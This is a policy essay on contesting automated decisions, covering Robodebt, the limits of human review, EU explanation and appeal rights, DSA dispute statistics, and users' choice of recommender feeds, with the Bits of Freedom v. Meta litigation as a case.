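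Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the second half. Averaged over the whole year, her income was A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appeared to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits, even though she had reported everything correctly.

Before Robodebt, staff would investigate a mismatch like this, often by asking the employer for pay records. Under the scheme, recipients like this woman had to disprove it themselves, sometimes with payslips that were several years old. If they could not, or never saw the letter, the government could treat the average as their actual income and demand repayment.

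Individual challenges did not stop the scheme. From 2017, a tribunal repeatedly found that averaging alone could not establish a debt. The government kept using the method and did not appeal these decisions. An appeal might have produced a public precedent. The government conceded in a court case only in November 2019 that a debt calculated this way was unlawful.

The Federal Court later put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, claimed from some 433,000 people. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" in 2023. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

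A competent official with the pay records could have spotted the error in the woman's case in minutes. Under the scheme, she had to find it herself, with less information about how the debt arose and no authority to cancel it, and many people paid money they did not owe.

### Is anyone owed a human decision?

Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, argues in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) that people should have a right to a "well-calibrated" machine decision instead of a human one. He finds no convincing general case for a right to a human decision. Human judgment is often biased and hard to explain too, and an official's stated reasons may not be the real ones.

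In statistics, a model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often events occur. For example, about 10% of the borrowers to whom it gives a 10% risk of default do default. Huq uses the term more broadly, so that a well-calibrated system must also respect due process, privacy and equality. Robodebt would not have met this standard.

Calibration describes how a system treats many people, so Marta, the loan applicant from the earlier sections, cannot tell from one refusal whether the bank's model is well calibrated. An auditor with thousands of records could. Huq's right therefore depends on somebody carrying out audits and acting on them.

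Others reply that people are owed more than an accurate decision. Alvarez-Pallete, Calderón and colleagues argue in *Personal Data as a Human Right* (2026) that human dignity cannot be reduced to calculation. They propose limits on high-stakes automation that a person could not waive by consenting. This is persuasive for a criminal sentence or a decision to take a child into care, where fair treatment includes being heard by someone who understands what is at stake. It is less persuasive for a small loan. A fixed ban would also override the choice of an applicant who prefers software because human recruiters have discriminated against her. Human review also does little to respect dignity when an official confirms a score in 1.2 seconds.

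One argument for human review is that somebody must be accountable for a decision, and software cannot be questioned in court or lose its job. But a named reviewer may have had little control over the outcome. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where the nearest human takes the blame for a system's failure, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. Accountability therefore seems to require holding the organisation responsible, whether or not an employee approved the result.

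The most practical reply is that every rule learned from data is wrong for some people, through no fault of theirs, as Sarah Cen and Manish Raghavan point out in *The Right to Be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*. Suppose a lender's model marks down anyone with a two-year gap in earnings. That may be sensible on average, but one applicant, Marta, spent those years caring for her father and has since returned to a permanent job.

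Cen and Raghavan argue that a decision-maker should not presume that a rule fits a particular person, even if the rule is accurate. It should first take reasonable care to rule out that the person is an exception, with more care the more harm a mistake would do. They propose considering how far the rule takes account of the individual, how uncertain its prediction is, and how serious the harm would be.

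A system could satisfy this right without a human, by asking Marta about the gap or by withholding a decision when the result is uncertain. Cen and Raghavan's position is therefore closer to Huq's than it first appears, but they add a duty to each person that a system can't meet just by performing well on average.

None of these positions fully covers the Declaration's commitment on choice. When a hospital's software books a cancer treatment without asking the patient, better calibration would not give her a say, and neither would having a doctor review and approve the booking.

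### When the software is usually right

As AI improves, the case for routine human correction gets weaker. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of 50 doctors in which those who could use a language model scored a median of 76%, and those who could not scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. Combining doctors and AI worked better in a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, cited in *AI Consilium* (2026). Doctors improved with AI whether it gave the first opinion or the second, but doctors and AI together still did not clearly outperform AI alone.

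A fairly good reviewer can make a very good system worse. For example, a reviewer who corrects half of the software's wrong decisions but also overturns 2% of its right ones can add more errors than they remove if the software is rarely wrong.

| Software's error rate | Errors without review | Errors the reviewer fixes | Errors the reviewer adds | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 500 | 180 | 680 |
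| 5% | 500 | 250 | 190 | 440 |
| 2% | 200 | 100 | 196 | 296 |
| 1% | 100 | 50 | 198 | 248 |

With these figures, review stops helping once the software's error rate falls below about 4%. The reviewer is equally skilled in every row, but more accurate software leaves fewer mistakes to find and more correct decisions that the reviewer could wrongly change.

The table counts all errors equally, but they are often not equally serious. A hospital might accept several unnecessary scans to avoid one missed tumour. A high average score also does not mean that a system is reliable for unusual cases, or that its designers chose the right goal. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the discriminatory hiring model was more accurate than the fair one.

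A second AI system could do the reviewing without getting tired or building up a backlog. But Kim, Garg and colleagues found that more accurate models tend to share mistakes, so a second model may approve the errors it is meant to catch. *Trusting the Tool* examines the related risk that an AI reviewer will rely too much on another tool's assurances.

Human review can remain useful if reviewers concentrate on the decisions most likely to be wrong. If 300 of the 10,000 people assessed by the software with a 2% error rate object, 100 of them rightly, the same reviewer fixes 50 errors and adds four. Total errors fall from 200 to 154, whereas reviewing all 10,000 files would raise them to 296. Reading only 300 files also leaves the reviewer time to consider whether someone is an exception. But this kind of review does nothing for the other 100 people with wrong decisions, who never objected.

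## Contesting a decision

To contest a decision, a person has to learn that an algorithmic system played a part, get the reasons, find evidence that the decision was wrong, and put her case to someone who can change it. If she gets stuck at one step, she doesn't reach the next. If the mistake is in the system and not just in her file, somebody should also fix it for everyone else.

Contestability is the practical ability to get through these steps. *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), by Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban, makes the best-known legal case for it. The paper argues that American proposals relied too much on checking systems in advance, and that individuals also need a right to challenge particular decisions. Its model is due process, the principle that an authority should hear a person before taking something from them. It notes that the GDPR names a right to contest but hardly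 describes it. US law on disputed credit card charges, by contrast, gives the card company fixed deadlines to acknowledge and settle a complaint.

Three EU laws cover parts of the route:

| Step | GDPR (solely automated decisions) | AI Act (high-risk systems) | DSA (platforms' decisions on content and accounts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning that a system was used | Article 15: on request | Article 26(11): the organisation must tell people | Article 17: the notice must state whether automation was involved |
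| Getting reasons | Article 15: "meaningful information about the logic involved" | Article 86: the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Article 17: the facts, the rule and why it applies |
| Getting evidence | Article 15: a copy of her own data | No right | Only the facts in the notice |
| Being heard | Article 22(3): a human, and a chance to give her view | No right | Article 20: a free complaint to the platform; Article 21: an outside body |
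| Having the decision changed | Article 22(3): a right to contest, with no set procedure | No right | Article 20: the platform must reverse unfounded decisions; Article 21: a non-binding ruling |
| Correcting the system for others | A data protection authority can order it | The supplier must fix a system that breaches the Act | Very large platforms must reduce systemic risks |

The DSA is the most complete of the three. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) calls the DSA's statement of reasons the most developed existing record of its kind, but notes that platforms differ greatly in what they submit to the Commission's public database of these statements.

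Articles 26(11) and 86 of the AI Act fill a gap in the GDPR because they also cover decisions that a human makes with a system's help. A loan applicant could use Article 86 even if an employee had read her file. But Article 26(11) will not apply before December 2027, and Article 86 probably won't be much use until then either, because it depends on the same category of high-risk systems. The AI Act also gives no right to a hearing, so someone who disagrees with the explanation has to seek a hearing under another law.

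### What a company has to explain

In the leading case on explanations, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, identified in the judgment as CK, a contract for €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her a poor risk. When she asked why, the agency sent her a score that showed very good credit and said it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting".

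An Austrian court held in October 2019 that the agency had broken the GDPR by explaining too little. That ruling was final, but the agency disclosed nothing more, and the Vienna authority responsible for enforcement decided that the agency had already done enough. CK went back to court. A court-appointed expert thought she needed her data, the formula, the value the agency had given her for each factor, and a list of other people's scores for comparison.

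The Court of Justice decided *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in 2025, more than five years after CK had won. It read Article 15 as giving people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the system worked and of its result. Even if the system is complicated, the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. In CK's case, the agency also had to explain why the score it sent her differed from the one that led to the refusal.

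The Court did not adopt the expert's list, because a formula or a description of every step in the calculation would not be concise and intelligible enough. It suggested that telling the person how far different data would have changed the result could be sufficient. This is sensible for a reader without training in statistics. But the expert had wanted the formula and the other scores so that CK could check the agency's account, and a short, clear explanation may not let her do that.

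Companies often refuse to explain a score because the method is a trade secret, as the German agency SCHUFA did. Under the judgment, a company that relies on secrecy must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. Austria had a rule that normally denied access if it would reveal a business secret. The Court held that EU law doesn't allow such a rule, because a country can't fix the result of this weighing in advance.

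A company can therefore no longer end the matter by invoking secrecy. It can still delay, because no outsider sees the information until the applicant complains or sues, and few people would spend years in court over a €10 phone contract.

### Why a reason may not be enough

Suppose Marta, the applicant for an €8,000 loan in the earlier sections, gets the kind of explanation the Court described, and it is accurate about what the software did. The bank tells her that her debts were high for her income, that a two-year gap in her earnings counted against her, and that it would have accepted her if she had earned €300 more a month.

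But the credit agency's file still lists a €4,000 debt that she has repaid, and she spent the two years caring for her father. Both are good grounds for a challenge, but the bank's letter does not mention the debt and gives her no way to prove that she was caring for him.

The statement about the €300 is a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change that would have produced a different result. It is useful if Marta accepts the refusal and wants to succeed next time. Researchers call this recourse. Contesting the decision instead means arguing that the bank should have accepted her as she was.

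In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) distinguishes explaining a decision from showing that it was wrong. He argues that current rules mostly provide explanations, while a person challenging a decision also needs to verify the data, compare her treatment with that of similar people, and test whether different inputs change the result. He proposes "evidentiary rights" that would let people do this before filing a lawsuit.

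Stewart supports this with 168 legal disputes about algorithms from 2012 to 2025. Among the resolved cases, challengers who obtained some evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109, and those who obtained none succeeded in one of 11. Once they had evidence, the quality of the organisation's explanation made almost no difference. The four challengers who received a detailed explanation but no evidence all lost.

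These figures are much weaker than they look. Stewart coded every case himself, and he acknowledges that lawyers tend to take cases they can prove and that a strong case may persuade a judge to order disclosure. He also counted a borderline case as having partial access if the challengers could make a specific, testable claim about the system, so "access" partly measures how good the case already was. The groups of cases without evidence are very small, and the totals differ slightly between his tables. The distinction between explanation and evidence is convincing without the percentages.

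Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, show why a counterfactual cannot by itself prove a refusal wrong. Suppose the bank would have accepted Marta with just €10 more a month. It would then be treating two almost identical applicants differently, which looks arbitrary. If similar people should get the same answer, one of the two decisions is wrong, but it could be the acceptance. Other common explanation methods have the same limit, since at best they reveal an error somewhere near her case.

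Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, are a little more hopeful, largely because they require less evidence. They define contestability as the provision of information that a person can use "as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked". The person only has to show a serious enough possibility of error to start a review. Freiesleben and colleagues want evidence that would justify overturning the decision. Marta needs a little evidence to get the bank to reopen her file, and then enough to get the decision overturned.

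### Marta's possible grounds

The repaid debt is the simplest case. Huang and Grote use a similar example, a mortgage applicant whose file contains a wrong debt-to-income ratio, and conclude that counterfactuals are a poor way to find such mistakes. The applicant would notice the error only if the lender's explanation happened to mention that ratio. Showing her the file is much easier. Article 15 of the GDPR already entitles Marta to her data, and other provisions let her have the entry corrected and generally require the agency to tell lenders that received the wrong one.

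She may still need to show that the debt affected the decision. Stewart would let her test the system with up to 50 queries within 30 days of the refusal. She would remove the €4,000, and the software would return a new score without revealing its inner workings. If the new score passes the bank's threshold, the debt affected the decision. She would still need her bank statement to prove that the debt was a mistake, since a lender is entitled to treat people with more debt differently.

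Caring for her father is harder to test, because the software probably has no field for it. Freiesleben and colleagues call such facts "overruling evidence", meaning that they may show a decision to be wrong even if it was right on the data the bank used. They prove that, with ideal models, more information never increases the expected number of wrong decisions. A real bank has no ideal model that includes every applicant's family history, so Marta has to persuade a person. She also has to realise that the gap can be explained and that the explanation matters. Huang and Grote therefore recommend case workers who know the system and can help people decide what to ask.

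Counterfactuals are most useful for contesting discrimination. If Marta would have got the loan had she been a man, with everything else unchanged, she has a strong reason to demand a review. But a bank choosing which counterfactual to send is unlikely to choose that one. Huang and Grote therefore want applicants to ask the model several questions of their own.

Even then, she may miss unfair treatment that depends on a combination of traits. For example, a system might treat women and immigrants fairly as separate groups but mark down immigrant women. Three yes-or-no traits can be changed in seven combinations, five in 31 and six in 63, so Stewart's 50 queries would cover every combination of five traits but not of six.

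The refusal may also have been partly due to chance. A bank can usually train many models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about individuals. Suppose it trains 100, and 70 refuse Marta while 30 accept her. Whichever answer is right, at least 30 of the models are wrong about her. Freiesleben and colleagues treat this disagreement, called "predictive multiplicity", as a ground for contesting the decision, and want banks to report it. It is a good reason to look at her file again, but it doesn't show that she should get the loan, because the 70 may be right.

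### Does European law already give her this evidence?

According to Freiesleben and colleagues, the GDPR arguably entitles people to all of it. The argument is strong for two items. Article 15 covers Marta's data, and her right under Article 22(3) to express her point of view would mean little if the bank could ignore the evidence she sent.

The argument for a right to test the model and learn how other models would have judged her is weaker. It depends on a broad reading of "explanation" and on a recital about minimising errors, and a recital can't create a duty on its own. It also fits badly with *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, where the Court of Justice accepted that one well-chosen counterfactual might be enough to explain a decision. Lawmakers would probably have to add these rights, but the Council's current position on the Digital Omnibus would instead let companies refuse more requests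 for data.

Companies reasonably object that someone with unlimited queries could reconstruct a model or learn how to trick it, and that training 100 models to answer one complaint is expensive. Stewart replies that a limit on queries prevents most copying and that few people would use the right. He cites about eight million disputes a year over the credit files of some 200 million US consumers, or 4%. But if few people use the right, it also corrects few errors. Companies could also tune the test version to look fairer than the real one, so Stewart wants regulators to run unannounced checks.

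Freiesleben and colleagues add that it may be questionable whether an organisation should automate a decision at all if it can't support a real challenge to it. This seems right for a hospital or a welfare office. But for a €10 phone contract, a full set of evidentiary rights could cost more than the customer stands to lose, and access to the file and a competent human would resolve most cases.

### Colorado's appeal right

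Colorado's 2024 AI law, SB 24-205, would have given people a way to contest decisions about loans, jobs, housing, healthcare and similar matters in which AI was a substantial factor. An organisation that decided against someone would have had to give them the principal reasons, let them correct wrong data and let them appeal. The appeal would have had to include human review if technically feasible, unless delay would harm the person.

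This was stronger in one respect than Article 22(3) of the GDPR, because an organisation could not avoid the appeal by having an employee approve the software's result. It was weaker on enforcement, because only the state's attorney general could act against violations, whereas in the EU Marta can also go to court herself.

No one in Colorado has been able to use this right. Lawmakers postponed the start from February to June 2026, then replaced the law in May 2026 with SB 26-189, which applies from 1 January 2027. The new law keeps the rights to an explanation after an adverse decision, to correction of wrong data and to human review, but it requires the review only to the extent commercially reasonable. A company that automated its decisions to reduce staff costs will probably argue that human review is too expensive.

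### What happens when people appeal

The best figures on appeals come from online platforms. Under Article 20 of the DSA, users have at least six months to complain to a platform about a decision on their content or account, and the platform may not use software alone to decide the complaint. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users appealed 165 million decisions this way, and platforms reversed 30% of them, almost 50 million.

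That is a great many corrections, and each took the user little more than a few clicks. The platforms' error rate across all decisions could be much lower than 30%, because people appeal when they think they have a case. But platforms judge these complaints themselves and may reject valid ones. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) points out that rulings by outside bodies show that some of the decisions a platform upheld were wrong too.

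Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies, which operate under Article 21 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), must be independent and charge users little or nothing (Hughes, 2026, *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up*). Hughes heads one of them, Appeals Centre Europe. In the first half of 2025, the bodies reviewed over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed.

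Appeals Centre Europe received more than 24,000 disputes from April 2025 to March 2026, of which about 12,400 were eligible. It made roughly 10,300 decisions, taking 65 days on average (*Transparency Report*, 2026).

| Result | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Overturned after seeing the content | 1,714 | 17% |
| Upheld after seeing the content | 1,193 | 12% |
| Decided for the user by default, because the platform did not send the content | 7,378 | 72% |

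Users won 88% of disputes overall, but only 59% of those in which the Centre could examine the content. Most default decisions concerned suspended accounts, where platforms were often unable or unwilling to supply the post that had led to the suspension. Evidence is again missing, and here even the body deciding the dispute can't get it. The Centre received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspensions but could review fewer than 150, and it overturned only 35% of those.

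A ruling for the user may also change nothing, because platforms only have to engage with these bodies in good faith. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports that content ended up as the Berlin body User Rights had recommended close to 90% of the time on TikTok and about 13% of the time on Meta's platforms. Fewer than 7% of the people who complained about Meta got what they wanted, compared with 69% for TikTok. Some of the co-authors work for User Rights and the rest for a company that sells moderation software, so both have an interest in more cooperation from platforms, but the gap between two companies under the same law is still too large to ignore. The Commission describes the overturned decisions as "restoring content and accounts", which seems to overstate their effect on Meta's platforms.

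### How many errors appeals correct

Suppose an organisation makes 1,000,000 decisions and 5% are wrong, which is 50,000 errors. If 10% of the people wronged appeal, there are 5,000 appeals. If 60% of those succeed, the organisation corrects 3,000 of the 50,000 errors, or 6%, and the other 47,000 remain.

The 10% is what remains after the earlier steps if half of the people wronged learn that a system was involved, half of those get reasons they can use, and 40% of those decide to appeal.

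| Situation | Errors corrected | Share of all errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10% appeal and 60% succeed | 3,000 | 6% |
| 10% appeal and all succeed | 5,000 | 10% |
| 50% appeal and 60% succeed | 15,000 | 30% |
| 10% appeal and 60% succeed, and the organisation also fixes one fault behind 20,000 errors | 21,800 | 44% |

Even if every appeal were decided correctly, 90% of the errors would remain. Getting more people to appeal helps more, which is a reason to prefer automatic notices to rights that people have to find out about themselves. The measure in the last row works best because it also helps people who never complained, provided that the organisation reruns the old decisions.

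European law is weakest at extending one person's successful challenge to others affected by the same fault. If Marta wins, Article 22(3) does not oblige the bank to look for the fault in other customers' files. Data protection authorities can order changes, but first they have to learn about the problem. Under the DSA, very large platforms can treat carrying out the dispute bodies' rulings as one way to reduce systemic risks (Eder et al.), but they don't have to. Australia's Robodebt scheme continued for years while a tribunal kept ruling for individual claimants.

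Some faults also cannot be seen in a single case. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2020) points out that a borrower refused on a bank's website cannot see whether the bank refuses a disproportionate share of women. But Stewart describes how the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission compared results across applicants to the tutoring company iTutorGroup and found that its hiring software was filtering out older people. The company settled for $365,000 in 2023.

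## Choosing how content is ranked and recommended

A recommender system is the algorithmic system that selects and orders what each user sees. On a video app, it makes hundreds of small decisions a day for each user, and unlike a loan refusal, none is worth a complaint on its own. EU law therefore gives users some control over the system.

### How a feed gets its order

A recommender system typically starts by gathering perhaps a thousand candidate posts out of millions, from accounts the user follows and from others that similar people have liked. It predicts how she will react to each post, combines the predictions into a score, and shows her the highest-scoring posts first.

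Social networks mostly predict engagement, meaning clicks, likes, replies and time spent. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports that in April 2023 Twitter (now X) predicted ten kinds of engagement, including whether a user would spend at least two minutes on a post.

An example with invented numbers shows why the choice of goal matters. Suppose the system scores each post by adding the predicted probability of a like to 10 times that of a reply. An alternative version also adds 2 times the predicted probability that the user would say she wants to see such posts.

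| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Engagement score | Chance she says she wants it | Score with her wishes included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger's angry political post | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.65 | 0.3 | 1.25 |
| Friend's holiday photo | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.8 | 1.90 |
| Report from a newspaper she follows | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.7 | 1.54 |

The angry post comes first on engagement because people argue with it. When her own wishes count, it comes last.

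Users could influence the ranking at any stage. They could limit the candidates to accounts they follow, keep their personal data out of the predictions, change the weights, or drop the score and sort by date. The DSA mainly gives them control over the use of their data.

### What Articles 27 and 38 require

Article 27 of the DSA covers all online platforms except those run by small companies. A platform must state in its terms the main parameters of its recommender systems, including which criteria matter most and why. It does not have to offer an alternative, but if it has several options, users must be able to choose between them and change their choice at any time, through a control that is easy to reach from where the ranked content appears.

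Article 38 applies only to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. For each recommender system, they must offer at least one option that does not rely on profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person.

That option need not be chronological. In April 2025, four digital rights groups complained to a regulator that Meta made it hard to choose a "non-algorithmic feed" on Facebook and Instagram and impossible to make it the default (GFF, 2025). But Article 38 does not require a feed without an algorithm. An app that showed everyone in Belgium the same popular videos would also comply.

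Article 38 also does not restrict what the platform is trying to achieve. *Recommendation Power* (Franck and Peitz, 2026) compares recommendations with what an independent adviser would suggest, and lists fifteen other objectives that may lead a platform to depart from that advice. A large online shop could switch off profiling and still list first the products that earn it the highest commission, as long as it disclosed this as a main parameter.

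The right may extend to advertising. *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025) argues that recommender systems also select adverts, so users of very large platforms should be able to turn off adverts based on profiling. If that is right, the option threatens many platforms' main source of income, giving them a reason to make it hard to find.

The most detailed official advice on offering the choice is in the EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026). Under the guidelines, platforms should present the options equally, avoid nudging users towards profiling and respect what they choose. While a user has the option without profiling on, the platform should also stop collecting data to profile them, because otherwise the option would only hide the results of the profiling.

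The EDPB adds that showing someone particular content could itself be a "decision" under Article 22 of the GDPR if the consequences are serious. That might apply to a job site whose software never shows a vacancy to a suitable candidate, though the Board says only that it cannot rule this out.

Very large platforms must also pay for yearly independent audits. *Beyond the Checkbox*, a 2026 paper on these audits, quotes Meta's auditor, EY, as finding that Facebook's control was available and "directly and easily accessible". The paper criticizes the auditors for not examining how people experience such controls. A Dutch court did consider this and reached a different conclusion from EY's.

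### Bits of Freedom v. Meta

The Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta in September 2025, shortly before a national election. Facebook and Instagram already had feeds without profiling, but according to Bits of Freedom (2025), Instagram hid its version behind the logo, and users who found it lost direct access to features such as their messages. The app also returned to the profiled feed when they reopened it.

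On 2 October 2025 the Amsterdam District Court ruled largely in the group's favour. *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) sets out the reasoning. Because choosing the other feed takes a deliberate act, the court did not accept that users who merely move to another part of the app have decided to undo that choice. Having to choose again each time leads to "choice fatigue" and infringes users' autonomy. The resets therefore conflicted with the wording of Article 27(3), the purpose of Article 38, and the DSA's separate ban on dark patterns (interface designs that impair free choice).

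The court gave Meta two weeks to make two changes for Dutch users:

- Keep a user's choice of feed when she moves around the platform or reopens it.
- Make the option without profiling directly and easily accessible on Facebook's home page, on Instagram's home page in the Android app, and in the Reels video sections of both.

The appeal judgment orders both changes, with a penalty of €100,000 a day up to €5 million, although the European Audiovisual Observatory describes the second as a recommendation.

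Meta argued that the measures should end with the election and that it would need six to twelve months to implement them. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2025) recorded that Meta asked for a suspension until 31 January 2026. It received one until 31 December 2025. The changes took effect on 6 January 2026, about three months after the judgment, but about 4% of users did not get them until at least mid-March.

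Shortly before the appeal hearing, Meta withdrew its objections to the finding that it had broken the DSA. On 10 March the Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2026) upheld the orders and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million, because Meta could have reached the old limit in 50 days. It rejected a complaint by Bits of Freedom about the small "v" that opens the feed menu in some parts of Instagram, because people commonly recognise that symbol as a drop-down menu. The court did not rule on the features that users lose when they switch, because Bits of Freedom had not made a claim about them. These judgments therefore do not settle whether a platform may lawfully keep the option easy to find but make it unpleasant to use.

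Meta has since taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court. Fabbri thinks the outcome could set an important precedent for Articles 27 and 38. That seems optimistic, since Meta's remaining appeal grounds were mostly about urgency and procedure. Reuters reports that Meta plans full proceedings. Those are more likely to test what the DSA requires. Meta says it is confident that it complies.

Meta also says that this is a matter for the Commission and European regulators, not for national courts. The Dutch government, in a written answer to the lower house of parliament, denied that the court had created a stricter national rule, but noted that the EU's Court of Justice has the last word on the DSA. Until the Court of Justice rules, users elsewhere in the EU may not have the lasting feed setting that Dutch users have.

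### The Commission's cases

The European Commission is the main enforcer of the DSA against very large platforms, but it has acted on feed choice mostly in cases involving online shopping. In June 2025 the Chinese marketplace AliExpress agreed to let users opt out of personalisation and to explain more clearly how it ranks products, according to CADE's *AliExpress agrees to binding EU rules on data and transparency*. The commitments are binding, so breaking them would breach the DSA. The European Commission's *Commission launches investigation into Shein under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced a case against the fashion retailer that covers the main parameters of its recommender systems and whether each has an easily accessible option without profiling.

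Complaints about social media have had less visible results. EDRi (2026) complained in March that YouTube makes its option counter-intuitive and hard to reach. Fabbri notes that by July the Commission had still not issued an official interpretation of Article 27(3).

The European Commission's larger cases against social networks rely on different provisions, Articles 34 and 35, which require very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. In July 2026 the Commission took the preliminary view that Meta should turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default on Facebook and Instagram and make their recommender system "less engagement-oriented". On 6 November, in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, it criticised "rabbit holes", in which a user who watches videos about sadness or body image gets more and more of them. Isola (2026), in *Can the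 EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, expects the findings to matter for other platforms with similar feeds. Meta and TikTok can still respond before any final decision.

These cases could change the feed for people who never open a settings menu, which Article 38 can't do. They also give the Commission more influence over what a feed should be like. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) calls the legal basis of the July finding contestable. An order to offer another feed is easier to defend, because it leaves the decision to the user.

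### Turning the algorithm on and off

During the 2020 US election, Guess and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta to move some consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw different political content, but their political attitudes and polarisation did not change detectably. If a feed algorithm does not affect what people think, the choice between feeds is mostly one of personal preference.

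However, the study tested only what happens when people leave the algorithm. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested the effects of switching the algorithm on as well as off, without X's cooperation. In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned active American users to X's algorithmic or chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished, some had to switch feeds and others kept the one they already had, so the researchers could compare the two groups.

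| Outcome | Effect of turning the algorithm on | Effect of turning it off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 points | −1.6 points |
| Gave priority to issues that Republicans emphasise | +4.7 points | +0.9 points |
| Called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 points | −1.0 point |
| Did not view Ukraine's president positively | +7.4 points | −0.8 points |
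| Followed at least one conservative account | +3.7 points | +0.2 points |

All the effects in the middle column are statistically significant, and none in the last column is. The comparison for people leaving the algorithm had 3,759 participants, three times as many as the other, so a shortage of participants does not explain the difference.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry partly to whom people follow. X's algorithm showed more posts from political activists and 58% fewer from news organisations than the chronological feed did. People new to the algorithm began to follow conservative activists. After seven weeks, their chronological feeds would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched, so returning to the chronological feed would not have restored what they saw before.

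This is an inference about individuals, because no participant had the algorithm switched on and then off again. The people who started on the chronological feed had also chosen it, and may react differently from those who accepted the default. The effects were modest, neither switch changed polarisation or party loyalty, and the results come from one platform under one owner. Still, the experiment offers a good explanation for why the Meta study found no effect, and weakens the idea that people can undo an algorithm's influence by switching it off.

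Experiments on individuals also do not show what would happen if everyone switched feeds. Milli and colleagues point out that ranking affects what people post, because they learn what gets attention. One user switching feeds does not change that. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) finds that a chronological feed makes the debate as a whole less segregated, an effect that does not appear when researchers study users one at a time.

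### How many people switch

Before the X experiment, 24% of participants used the chronological feed and 76% the algorithmic default. This is one of the few available figures, and it probably overstates uptake among ordinary European users, because the participants were active American users from a survey panel and X had put its two feeds side by side in tabs. The trade publication Social Media Today says that most people do not use Instagram's optional feeds, but gives no numbers. In August 2025 the Commission was looking for outside experts to help find out how often users switch to an option without profiling.

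Low uptake doesn't measure what people want if the setting keeps resetting, so a platform can't use it to prove that most people like the default, though some surely do. Suppose 1,000 users choose the other feed and 5% of those still using it give up each time they have to choose it again. After 30 resets, which could take three days of normal use, only about 215 remain. The platform could then report that about one in five kept the feed, although all 1,000 had wanted it.

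People also try to influence their feeds in ways that uptake figures do not measure. In the interviews for *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), 12 participants said they had left an app or switched to another when its recommendations became repetitive or no longer suited them. One man watched a couple of videos about OpenAI, got a flood of AI content, and stayed away until it subsided. Participants rarely opened the page that showed only the accounts they followed, because those posts already appeared in the main feed. Users may therefore ignore an alternative feed even when they are unhappy with the main one.

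Meta is well placed to settle part of this dispute. Its Dutch users have had a choice that lasts since January 2026, so it could compare how many of them use it with Dutch uptake in 2025 and with uptake in a neighbouring country such as Belgium. If uptake stayed low, the argument that people prefer the default would be much stronger.

### Is a chronological feed any better?

A chronological feed can be worse for the user. It favours accounts that post often, and it is little use to someone who follows hardly anyone. In the Meta study, it also increased the amount of content from untrustworthy sources. Engadget's *Instagram’s chronological feed is back* quotes Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, as saying that before the app dropped the chronological feed in 2016, people missed 70% of posts, including almost half of those from close connections. The second number matters more, because people with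 limited time will miss most posts in any order, but a good ranking can at least make sure they see the ones from close friends.

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues asked 806 Twitter users about the first ten posts from their algorithmic and chronological feeds, without telling them which was which. Overall, users liked the algorithm's selection only slightly better, by 0.06 standard deviations. For political posts, they preferred the chronological selection by 0.18 standard deviations. The algorithm's posts were also angrier and more hostile to political opponents. Neither feed clearly gave people what they said they wanted, so a choice between only these two is rather poor.

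### Goals, outside rankers and defaults

Platforms could instead let users influence the goal of the ranking. Milli and colleagues simulated this by re-sorting about 20 posts for each user according to whether the user had said they wanted to see posts like them. The re-sorted feeds were less angry and less partisan, but mainly because they contained fewer posts from the other political side. It seems some people would use more control to avoid their opponents. This is uncertain because the pool of posts was small, and a platform with millions to choose from might find polite posts from opponents that users would accept.

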